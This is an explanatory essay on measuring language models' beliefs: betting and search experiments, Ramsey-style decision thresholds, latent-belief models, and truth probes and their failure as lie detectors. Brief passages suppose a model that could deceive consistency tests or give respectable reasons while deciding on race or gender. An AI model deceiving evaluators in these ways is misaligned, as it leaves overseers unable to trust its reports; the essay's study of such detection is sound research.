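In the betting experiment, the models judged whether future events would happen, such as an AI company earning at least $100 billion in 2027. They then saw a market's probability for the same event and bet some of an imaginary $100. Being confident of an event isn't enough reason to bet on it. If I think it 70 percent likely and the market has it at 80 percent, I should bet against it. If my probability *p* is higher than the market's probability *m*, I should bet on it, and under one standard rule for growing one's money I should stake

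(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

of what I have. With *p* at 0.554 and *m* at 0.454, that is $18.30 out of $100.

A model might get this sum wrong, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether it at least bet on the right side. They first offered bets on a fair coin at odds that were plainly wrong, and every model except Gemma always chose the right side. The models did much worse on 366 real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. No model bet in line with its own confidence more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet against theirs more often than not.

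The next experiment used 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, the models were told to answer each question or, only if unsure, to use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. Nobody can say exactly how unsure a model should be before it searches, so the researchers measured only whether it searched less as its confidence rose. They scored this from +1, for a perfectly consistent pattern, to −1, for the exact reverse. Most scores were moderately positive, but Llama's searches were almost unrelated to the probabilities it gave, and Mistral's to the confidence it stated.

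Finally, a user told the model that its answer was incorrect, and the researchers recorded whether the model conceded. A consistent model should defend an answer more often when it is confident than when it is doubtful. The table gives each model's average score on the same scale over four sets of questions. Confidence was measured by the probability of "true".

| Model | Consistency under challenge |
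|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is surprisingly far below the much smaller Gemma. A model's consistency was also only weakly correlated with its calibration, averaging 0.17 across the three experiments, compared with 0.51 for its performance on the task. With seven models these estimates are rough, but they don't support the idea that a well-calibrated model will act on its confidence.

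### Was it the right belief?

A model may bet against its own confidence because it has no settled belief about the question, because the researchers measured something other than the belief it acts on, or because it has the belief but fails to use it. Pal and colleagues think faulty measurement and unstable models probably both contribute.

Their results depended heavily on how they measured the models' confidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama's consistency under challenge was −0.89 when they took its confidence from the probability of "true" and +0.64 when they took it from repeated answers, even though Llama had defended and abandoned the same answers in both cases. On graduate-level science questions, switching from the first method to the second raised Mistral's score from −0.47 to +0.76 and lowered Gemma's from a perfect 1.00 to 0.12. An evaluator who used only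 one of these methods could easily report a large gap between belief and action that the other method would not show.

The bets are harder to explain this way. A model that changed its mind on seeing the market's probability should have moved towards it, which would make its bet smaller but leave it on the same side. When Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about how much risk to take, about 90 percent of the bets stayed on the same side, so something fairly stable guided them, and it wasn't the confidence that the researchers had measured. The models may have reached a different view by reasoning, which the betting prompt allowed and the true-or-false question, limited to a one-letter answer, did not. However, the models had also analysed the question before stating a figure, and their bets often contradicted that figure too.

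Some evidence also suggests that the models had no settled confidence to begin with. When Pal and colleagues told three of the models to state their confidence along with each answer, consistency under challenge, measured by repeated answers, rose by 0.19 on average. Stating a figure may have given the models something to be consistent with.

Kingston and colleagues asked for the model's belief in a separate call after the action, and the two prompts differed. In the belief prompt, they told the model to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit, but they didn't describe the opponent in the action prompt. The model might have acted sensibly on a different assumption about its opponent, so they claim only that the two outputs are inconsistent.

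One way to avoid this is to ask for the belief and the action in the same reply. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) did so with a version of chess in which players can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and win by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model gave its move and its probabilities for where that piece was. When Joshi asked about isolated positions instead, the results overstated performance during real games by 28 percentage points for one model and 41 for another.

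In these games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50 percent likely to be royal, and only one was. Its calibration was terrible, but its actions were consistent with its stated beliefs, because a player who thinks a piece is royal would capture it. Joshi makes the same distinction, noting that a model can act consistently on badly calibrated beliefs. The result would be less informative if the model had chosen its move first and then picked a probability to suit it. Asking for the move and the probability together makes it more likely that they concern the same situation, but also makes it easier for one to influence the other.

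### Information that doesn't reach the action

If a model has a belief but fails to use it, it should play a game better when someone else works out what follows from the belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with three models of 20 to 70 billion weights. In the main experiment, a model and an opponent repeatedly chose A or B at the same time. The prompt listed the payoffs and all earlier moves. The opponent chose A with a fixed probability, which the model had to estimate.

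The researchers trained probes to read this probability from the model's internal activity, then calculated which action would have the highest expected payoff if the probability were correct. In about 95 percent of games, that action had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B's play closed only 34 percent of the gap between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded probability would have closed 96 percent of the remaining gap. The pattern was the same when the researchers used the models' stated beliefs instead.

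Part of the trouble was that the models favoured the letter A. They often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B. Swapping the labels showed that they preferred the letter itself, not whichever option came first. No belief about the opponent could justify this preference. In one example from Sobotka and colleagues, A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points and B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so a player who wants points should choose B whatever the opponent does. Choosing B therefore reveals nothing about what the player expects the opponent to do, and a mistaken expectation can't explain choosing A.

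It is less clear how far the decoded estimates were the models' own beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues report that a simple predictor working from the visible history estimated the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe may have picked up little more than a tally of past moves. The finding about stated beliefs is more convincing here because the models produced those estimates themselves. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they could not work anything out in the reply. With a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

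The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to shift the estimate. In the A-or-B games, this moved the models' play in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance, so the estimate had some influence on their play, but not much. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed their play far more, though it didn't reliably earn them more points.

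Okcu and colleagues tried to estimate a model's beliefs and values together. They had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, navigate a nine-by-nine text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, reasoned in writing and chose to go left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts.

To estimate the model's beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible states. To estimate its values, they assumed that it picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(*g*), where *g* is how much the model values the resulting state, and looked for the values that best fitted its choices.

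They could then calculate the expected regret of each action, or how much value the model gave up by choosing it, and split this in two:

*expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information*

The belief-action gap is the expected value a model loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs. The value of perfect information is how much more it could expect to get than that best action gives if it knew its state for certain before choosing. Its expected regret is the sum of the two. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to being on a square where going left is worth 10 and going right is worth nothing, and 0.2 to being on a square where the reverse holds. Given these beliefs, left is worth 8 on average and right is worth 2. If the model knew which square it was on, it could get 10. It goes right, so its expected regret is 8. The belief-action gap is 6 of this, because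 left was worth 6 more than right, and the value of perfect information is the other 2.

Okcu and colleagues compared the actions the model chose after reasoning with those it chose when it had to answer immediately. The belief-action gap was 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 with it. Total regret fell by less, from 0.681 to 0.582, because the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Reasoning didn't seem to give the model a clearer picture of the maze. On states not seen in training, the probes decoded the model's exact position 35 percent of the time before reasoning and 13 percent afterwards. But the model's actions fit better with the beliefs that the probes could still read.

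The size of the improvement is uncertain because the estimates of value were poor. They predicted 29 percent of the model's choices before reasoning and 45 percent after it, while guessing among four directions would give 25 percent. The researchers also fitted the estimates separately for the two conditions, so the gap may have shrunk partly because choices made after reasoning were easier to fit. The problem of belief and desire arises here too, since the researchers could work out values from choices only by treating the model as if it knew which state it was in.

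Three collisions with walls are simpler to interpret. In each, the model chose to move into a blocked square, but it correctly reported a wall when the researchers showed it the same maze and asked about that direction. So it could detect the wall from the maze. However, as Okcu and colleagues point out, the question may have brought out information that the model never used when it chose its move.

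The model's written reasoning had a much larger effect on its moves. When the researchers gave it one position along with part of its reasoning about another, it mostly preferred the move that went with the reasoning. Adding a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct changed its preference every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 percent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. In the decisions the researchers followed closely, its preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of its reports about the current state of the maze was correct.

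On the behavioural definition, a model that walks into a wall does not believe the wall is there, because it moves as it would if it had observed an open square. But one collision is weak evidence of this, because these models choose partly at random and there may be no single move the model "would have made". An evaluator could run the same position many times, with the wall and without it. If the model makes the same move much less often when the wall is there, the wall usually does affect its choice, and the collision was a lapse, like that of someone who puts salt in her coffee even though she knows which jar holds the sugar. If it makes the move just as often, its correct report of the wall is the only evidence that it believes the wall is there.

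## Can a model's beliefs be inferred from its preferences between options?

Many combinations of belief and desire can explain the same action. A choice between options with known payoffs narrows them down. Suppose a man turns down a bet that pays £3 if it rains and costs him £1 if it doesn't. If he cares only about money, he must think the chance of rain is at most 25 percent. The preference test applies this reasoning to language models. It attributes a belief to a model based on its choices between options whose payoffs depend on whether a proposition is true.

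### Ramsey's method

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out the idea in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure, and someone who could tell him is standing across the fields. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask. Suppose the wrong road would add 60 minutes to his journey, and he would go at most 15 minutes out of his way to ask. Then he must put the chance that he is wrong at 15/60, so his credence that he is right is 0.75.

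Ramsey thought that bets for money measure credence only roughly, because people differ in how much an extra pound matters to them and in whether they like betting. He therefore wanted to use people's preferences alone to measure both their credences and how much they value things. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* describes Ramsey's work as a proposal for measuring credences empirically, together with a somewhat incomplete theorem about the preferences that make such measurement possible.

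The method starts with a proposition that the person believes to degree 0.5 and doesn't care about for its own sake (Ramsey called the latter property being "ethically neutral"), such as that a coin will land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explain how to recognise such a proposition. Suppose a woman prefers a fortnight in Paris to staying at home, and she can choose between two offers. The first gives her the fortnight if the coin lands heads and keeps her at home otherwise, and the second swaps these outcomes. If she is indifferent between the offers, her credence in heads is 0.5. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first.

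The tester can then use the coin to measure values. If she is indifferent between a weekend in Paris for certain and a coin toss between the fortnight and home, the weekend is worth exactly halfway between the two. Once the tester has enough values, he can measure her credence in any other neutral proposition *q*. He looks for a best outcome *A*, a middle outcome *B* and a worst outcome *C* such that she is indifferent between getting *B* for certain and getting *A* if *q* is true and *C* if it is false. Then

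*cr(q) = (value of B − value of C) / (value of A − value of C)*

In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of these numbers. He now took subjective probability to be a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility, where utility measures how much someone values an outcome. On this reading, a tester doesn't have to find a feeling of confidence in the person, so the method looks well suited to a language model.

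### The decision threshold

Most of the decisions in this report have a simpler form. An agent can act or decline. If it acts, it gains *g* if the proposition is true and loses *l* if it is false, and if it declines, nothing changes. An agent with credence *p* can expect acting to be worth

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

Declining is worth 0, so acting is better when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *l*. Adding *p* × *l* to both sides gives *p* × (*g* + *l*) > *l*, and therefore

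*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Ramsey's formula gives the same number when *A* is worth *g*, *B* is worth 0 and *C* is worth −*l*, because the agent is indifferent exactly at the threshold.

In the backup case, suppose that deleting the original saves $10 if the backup is complete and costs $990 if it isn't. The threshold is 990/1000, or 0.99. An assistant with a credence of 0.95 should decline, because it can expect to lose $40 on average by deleting. Its refusal shows only that its credence is no higher than 0.99, and even that depends on its valuing the outcomes at these amounts. (Brian Weatherson has proposed an account of outright belief in terms of preferences too, but the threshold concerns only credence.)

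Varying the payoffs gives a better estimate. If the assistant deletes the original when the possible loss is $90 but declines when it is $190, its credence lies between 0.9 and 0.95.

### What the method assumes about values

The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. As the computer scientist Bryan Wilder summarises it in a blog post, an agent whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function under some probability distribution, and we can call those probabilities its beliefs.

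To get a single probability out of the agent's choices, Savage has to assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whichever way the world turns out. Suppose a football fan is indifferent to a bet that wins her £10 if her team wins and loses her £10 if it doesn't. By the formula, her credence that the team will win is 0.5. But if money is worth three times as much to her when the team wins, because she will be out celebrating, her credence is only 0.25, since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. More bets on the same match would not show which credence she has, because her choices depend only on her credence multiplied by what the money is worth to her.

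When studying people, researchers usually assume that more money is better and hope that its value doesn't depend much on whether the event happens. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, argue that it is hard to justify assuming any particular utility function for a language model. Credible incentives are also hard to create in a simulation, since a model that wins ten imaginary points receives nothing. An assistant trained to avoid doing damage might treat the loss of a database as far worse than the $990 in the prompt. The tester would then use the wrong threshold and infer the wrong credence.

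### Testing a stated probability without knowing the values

Yamin and colleagues avoid the problem by starting with the probability that the model states, rather than trying to derive one from its choices. They test whether an agent who really held that probability could have made those choices, whatever its values were.

This imaginary agent does not have to be perfectly rational. It takes each action *a* with some probability *q_a*, and it sets these probabilities to maximise

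Σ *q_a* × (expected utility of *a*) − *C(q)*

where *C* is a cost that can lead it to vary its choices or to stay close to a habit. It can therefore make mistakes, especially when two actions are nearly as good as each other. Its utilities can be almost anything, but they may depend only on the action and the true state of the world. In a medical task, that means they depend on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is ill, not on how the prompt describes the patient. Without this restriction, one could explain any behaviour at all, for instance by supposing that the agent simply likes to diagnose diabetes in men over sixty.

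Two testable conditions follow. Let *θ* be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and let *p* be the probability of illness that the model states. The first condition is

*a* ⊥ *θ* | *p*

which means that among patients with the same stated probability, the model's action carries no further information about who is ill. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of having a disease. It diagnoses the disease in 20 of them, of whom 15 turn out to be ill, compared with 15 of the other 80. Its diagnoses must reflect something about the patients that its figure of 30 percent left out. Caution can't explain this, because a cautious agent would be equally cautious about all 100.

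An agent that acts at random and reports random numbers would meet this condition too, so the second condition requires choices to move with the stated probability. If there are only two actions, the model must become more likely to diagnose the disease as *p* rises. For more than two, let *d_a* be how much more action *a* is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. Then for any two stated probabilities with *p* lower than *p′*,

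Σ *q_a(p)* × *d_a* ≤ Σ *q_a(p′)* × *d_a*

The inequality means that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift on balance towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. The researchers don't need to know the values of *d_a*, because a program searches for any set of values, not all equal, that satisfies the inequality. If no such set exists, no utility function can reconcile the choices with the stated probabilities.

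Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meeting both conditions behaves exactly like some agent of this kind that holds the stated probabilities. They say that meeting the conditions is closer to failing to refute the model's report than to proving it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

Meeting both conditions also doesn't show that a model is 30 percent confident when it says 30 percent. The conditions depend only on which patients get the same figure and which get a higher one, so a model that met them would still do so if it halved every probability before stating it.

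### Four diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues applied these tests to four medical tasks. The heart disease task used hospital records, and the diabetes task used a large telephone survey. The other two tasks, judging whether a child has a fever and whether a crying infant has colic, used statistical models that a pediatrician had built. For each task, the researchers sampled 200 cases and repeated each one five times. A language model stated a probability in one conversation and, in another, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

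All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To see how badly, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then measured how much its error fell when it also had the model's action. For the second test, they sorted the stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and found the smallest rise in the sum above between neighbouring groups, using the most favourable values of *d_a* on a scale from 0 to 1. A model passes if this number is positive. The table gives their reported averages over the four tasks.

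| Model | Fall in prediction error when the action is added | Smallest rise between groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The researchers conclude that stated probabilities imperfectly summarize what guides the models' decisions, but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This holds on average, but the discrepancies vary widely between tasks. The action reduced the error by 16.3 percent for heart disease but only 2.1 percent for fever, and DeepSeek's figure for heart disease was 22.4 percent.

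In the second test, nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and six were borderline because their confidence intervals included zero. The only clear failure was Llama on fever. Llama still had the second-highest average, so its choices mostly followed its stated probabilities, even though those probabilities left out a lot of the information in its choices.

The models may have failed the first test because they have information they don't report, but an honest model whose answers vary slightly would also fail. If its stated probability for a patient changes a little each time, a single figure loses some information, and the model's action may well recover part of it. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.10, so this explanation remains possible.

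They also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, which gives an honest report the best expected score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the probabilities about as much as asking again did. For Llama, it changed them by about 0.22, more than twice as much.

The decision tests don't require a model's stated probabilities to obey the rules of probability. One such rule is that the chance that a patient has heart disease should equal the average of the chances with and without some further finding, weighted by how likely the finding is. The models usually departed from this rule much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily follow it more closely.

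### One number behind sixteen answers

If a single report is noisy, it makes sense to collect many and look for what they have in common, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant in separate conversations how likely the backup is to be complete, whether she should rely on it, and whether the assistant would bet on it. If the assistant has a degree of belief that the backup is complete, some of its answers should help to predict the others. Smolin and Wilder represent this degree of belief as a latent belief, a hidden number that they infer from many of a model's outputs.

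They used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. In the first, a model read a patient's details and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and considered whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials from a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

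For every case, the model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the proposition was. The model had to answer one with a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing between ranges of probability. The other 13 prompts asked for a decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 specified when to act.

Those 12 came in matched sets of three. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 percent. Another said that missing a sick patient was nine times as costly as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. With *g* = 9 and *l* = 1, the threshold for the bet is 1/10, and someone who minimises expected cost would apply the same threshold to the second prompt.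 So an agent that follows the instructions and maximises expected value should give the same answer to all three. In general, if *r* is the ratio in the prompt,

*threshold* = 1 / (*r* + 1)

Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

They then gave each case a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, for the model's degree of belief. They assumed that the chance of acting on a given prompt depends on *z* in this way:

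log-odds of acting = *α* + *β* × (log-odds of *z*)

The log-odds of a probability *x* is log(*x* / (1 − *x*)). The numbers *α* and *β* depend on the prompt but not on the case. *β* must be positive, so the model must become more likely to act as *z* rises, and a large *β* means a sharp switch from declining to acting. The model is equally likely to act or decline when the log-odds of *z* equals −*α*/*β*. That value of *z* is the model's actual threshold, which may differ from the one in the prompt. To fix the scale, the researchers required the model's numerical probability reports to average to *z*.

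These restrictions matter, because with flexible enough curves a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour.

The researchers kept a fifth of the cases for testing and estimated *α* and *β* on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

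### How well the number predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Scores generally rose with the models' overall capability, and the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. A weak model's chance of acting rose slowly and unevenly with *z*, while a strong model came closer to switching from declining to acting at a single value.

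One number appears to be enough for these tasks. Giving each case two hidden numbers, or allowing more complicated curves, made no detectable improvement.

As a harder test, the researchers fitted their equations to two of the three prompt forms (stated thresholds, costs and bets) and predicted decisions in the third, or fitted them to two subjects and predicted decisions about the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even when both the form and the subject were new, but were considerably less accurate for weaker models. To predict a weaker model's answers, an observer would first need to see it answer each kind of question.

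These results also bear on the assertion test. Keeling and Street argued that a model's reported confidence may not track its credence. In this study, the best models' numerical reports alone gave over 90 percent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. That is a strong reason to take seriously a capable model's report about a one-off decision like these. Weak models' reports were a much poorer guide.

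Smolin and Wilder also repeated the first test from the medical study, using the inferred belief instead of a single stated probability. For highly capable models, the leftover connection between action and truth was below 5 percent in relative terms. This fits the idea that noisy reports caused part of the earlier failures, but doesn't establish it, because most of the models and tasks were different and the inferred belief was based partly on the decision they were testing.

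### Different wording, same threshold

Suppose a model says that a patient has a 60 percent chance of kidney disease, then turns down a bet that wins two points if the patient has it and loses one otherwise. The bet is worth taking at any probability above 33.3 percent, so the model should accept. An evaluator might conclude that it has no coherent belief about the patient.

Smolin and Wilder suggest another explanation. They compared the thresholds in the prompts with those that three of the models actually used. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instructions most closely, then Qwen3 32B, then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models' thresholds also changed with the wording, and these models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't presented as a bet. Ramsey expected some people to have the same reluctance to bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion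 could make this reluctance reasonable, but they take no position on whether it is.

The model in the example may therefore apply a threshold of 70 percent to bets. If it regularly accepts such bets when it puts the probability at 80 percent and declines them at 60, its degree of belief still helps explain its choices, even though it doesn't follow the rule the evaluator assumed. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these may not correspond directly to probabilities.

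The comparison would also expose a mismatch between stated probabilities and actions that the medical study's tests would miss. If a model halved its probabilities before stating them but otherwise followed instructions, it would start acting at a stated probability of 10 percent when the threshold was 20 percent, with a similar mismatch at every other threshold. An evaluator still couldn't tell from this alone whether the model was misstating its confidence or was unusually willing to act, so the problem of separating belief from desire partly remains.

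### One case, several lines of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder then asked whether the belief they had measured is a property of the trained weights alone. If it is, a model's opinion of a case shouldn't depend much on how it reasoned about that case on one occasion.

To check, they told Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason in writing about how likely the proposition was, without telling them to give a number. They did this five times for each of 30 cases in each subject. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning five separate times and state a probability, which produced 750 probabilities per model and subject. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it was continuing. In Werewolf, for instance, a model might answer around 0.3 after one piece of reasoning and around 0.6 after another.

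In a second experiment, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and put all 16 prompts after each one. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning did, sometimes much better. But answers that followed different reasoning usually still helped predict each other, presumably because the models shared the same training and were responding to the same case.

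So the weights alone don't determine what a model believes about a particular patient or player. This supports the view that whatever holds such a belief is tied to a conversation. It doesn't show whether the holder is the single running instance, as Beckmann and Butlin favour, or the thread, as Chalmers favours. The continuations were independent and shared only the weights and the preceding text. A researcher would need to have a different model continue from the same reasoning to separate the two views, and nobody did that here. The figure of one half is also only a share of the variation, which may itself be small. If all 25 answers to a case lie between 0.02 and 0.04, it hardly matters how much of the difference comes from the reasoning.

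Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations so that stating a belief couldn't influence the decision. However, the model's reasoning may lead to different opinions in the two conversations. Starting both from the same reasoning would remove much of this difference.

### Only low thresholds

Every threshold that Smolin and Wilder stated or implied in their 12 specified decisions lay between 5 and 33.3 percent. In these decisions, as with screening, acting by mistake does little harm and failing to act does a lot. A model that follows these thresholds will often act on a proposition it thinks is probably false.

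In the backup case, by contrast, the assistant thinks the proposition is probably true but declines to act because a mistake would be serious. The study doesn't test this, since a model could get all 12 decisions right without ever having to decline to act on something it thought more likely than not. It should also answer all 12 in the same way whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.99, so these decisions provide little evidence about differences between high credences. The plain decision in each subject specified no threshold, and the medical study let models defer without varying how serious an error would be.

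The design would be easy to extend to higher thresholds. A bet that wins one point and loses nine has a threshold of 90 percent, and one that wins one point and loses 99 has a threshold of 99 percent. But good performance at low thresholds doesn't guarantee good performance at high ones. A model trained to be cautious might accept a 10 percent threshold in a harmless test but refuse a serious risk at any credence, or it might treat 90 and 99 percent as the same.

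### Does prediction show possession?

Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. For example, a bank's computer gives each customer a credit score, which predicts whether the bank will offer a loan, how large it will be and how soon a late payment will trigger a letter. All these decisions depend on that one score, and each may have a threshold. Yet few people would say the computer believes a customer will repay.

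Wilder agrees that predictability is not enough. Like the interpretationists, he asks whether treating a system as roughly rational predicts what it does. This test suggests a difference between the models and the bank's computer. The computer cannot adjust its decisions to a new instruction, such as to treat wrongly refusing a loan as nine times worse than making a bad one. The strongest models could do this well enough for Smolin and Wilder to predict their answers to a type of question that was not used to fit the equations.

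A study of a different kind of choice offers the sceptic more support. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. The researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's choices, with a weight for each attribute. The formula predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems, but the models' own statements about which attribute had mattered most agreed with it only 61 percent of the time.

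The models were clearly not choosing or explaining at random. When one attribute was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, they almost never named it. Freedman and Toni call the overall pattern "superficial belief", meaning that the models behave as if they had certain priorities but have limited ability to say what those are. Some of the disagreement between the formula and the models' explanations may come from the formula, which is only a reconstruction. If safety and effectiveness contributed almost equally to a choice, naming either would be reasonable. Still, the results show that an observer can find a quantity that predicts a model's choices well even though the model reports it poorly. Smolin and Wilder's best models, by contrast, could report the relevant number quite accurately. Freedman and Toni also found something closer to a set of preferences than to a belief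 about the world.

Even if a model's answers could be predicted more accurately, they might not come from a single belief. In the kidney study, all 16 prompts contained the same patient's details. If 16 good doctors each answered a different question about one patient, their answers would fit together well, although no single doctor's belief lay behind them all. Better doctors would agree more closely, so the fact that stronger models are more predictable doesn't show that their answers come from one belief. The branching experiment helps, because answers that followed the same reasoning fitted together better than answers that only concerned the same case. But the doctors would also agree more closely if they had all read the same colleague's notes, so the shared reasoning could explain this result without a single belief behind the answers.

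## Must a belief also be found inside the network?

Sixteen doctors can give consistent answers without sharing a single belief, and nobody could tell this from the answers alone. A researcher who has a language model's weights can look at every number the network computes as well as its answers, so we can ask whether a belief should show up in those numbers too.

Some philosophers think a belief must also be found inside the network, and they usually illustrate this with a lookup table. Suppose a machine stores a sensible reply, written by a person, to every question an engineer could ask about last night's backup, and prints the reply that matches the question. It would say that the backup is complete, advise against running it again, and accept good bets that it is complete, so it would pass every test described so far. A representationalist would still say that the machine believes nothing,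 because nothing in it represents the backup as complete. It has only separate entries, and changing one would leave the others as they were.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a more practical reason for looking inside the network. They accept that many theories of belief don't require any particular internal state, but they doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model, partly because the model has nothing real to win or lose on a bet. However, researchers can read and alter a model's internal states and then restart it with no memory of what they did, which no psychologist can do with a person.

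Their argument about behaviour is somewhat out of date. They wrote that language models do no long-term planning, but models now use tools and carry out long tasks, so there is much more behaviour to observe. Smolin and Wilder conclude from behaviour alone that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting highly capable models. The worry about deception remains, though. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and explains its recommendations, which it might base on race or gender while giving respectable reasons.

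Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should start from behaviour instead. The woman who handles an unloaded gun as though it were loaded accepts that it is loaded but doesn't believe it. A scanner might find a state in her brain that stands for "the gun is loaded" and guides her hand, but the scan wouldn't show whether she believes it or only accepts it. According to Friedman and Duede, philosophers tell the two apart by looking at many situations. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to the next, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. They think current methods of reading a network are far too coarse to show the difference.

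The two views differ less than they seem to, because Herrmann and Levinstein also say that a state must guide what the model does to count as a belief. An internal pattern that never affected anything would not be a belief on either view.

### How to train a truth probe

Most attempts to find beliefs in a network use probes. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements she can confidently label true or false and runs each one through the language model. For each statement, she saves the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at some layer, usually at the last word. In "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence, because the model computes the activations at each word from that word and the ones before it.

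The probe sees these numbers but not the sentence. In the simplest kind, if *h* is the list of activations, the probe outputs

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *w* · *h* means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The output always lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. One can picture *w* as a direction in the space of possible activations, often called a truth direction, with the probe measuring how far along it a statement lies.

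Azaria and Mitchell used a more flexible probe, a small neural network, on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained it on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that what it had learned wasn't specific to the training subjects. It did well, and at first this seemed like a step toward a lie detector.

### Two failed lie detectors

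In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. Their probes also did well at first. But the original statements contained hardly any negations, so they added some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when the facts were negated, even for probes trained on data that included negated statements about companies.

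The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences. A probe that detected whether the words in a sentence commonly appear together would fail in the same way, because "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" combines "earth", "orbit" and "sun" just as the true sentence does.

They also tried a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its negation, and trains the probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1. If *p* is the probe's output for the statement and *n* its output for the negation, training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

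(1 − *p* − *n*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *n*)²

The first part penalises inconsistency. The second part stops the probe from getting a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. But the formula doesn't measure whether the answers are true, so a probe that gives 0.99 to "The earth is flat" and 0.01 to its negation scores 0.0001, where 0 is perfect.

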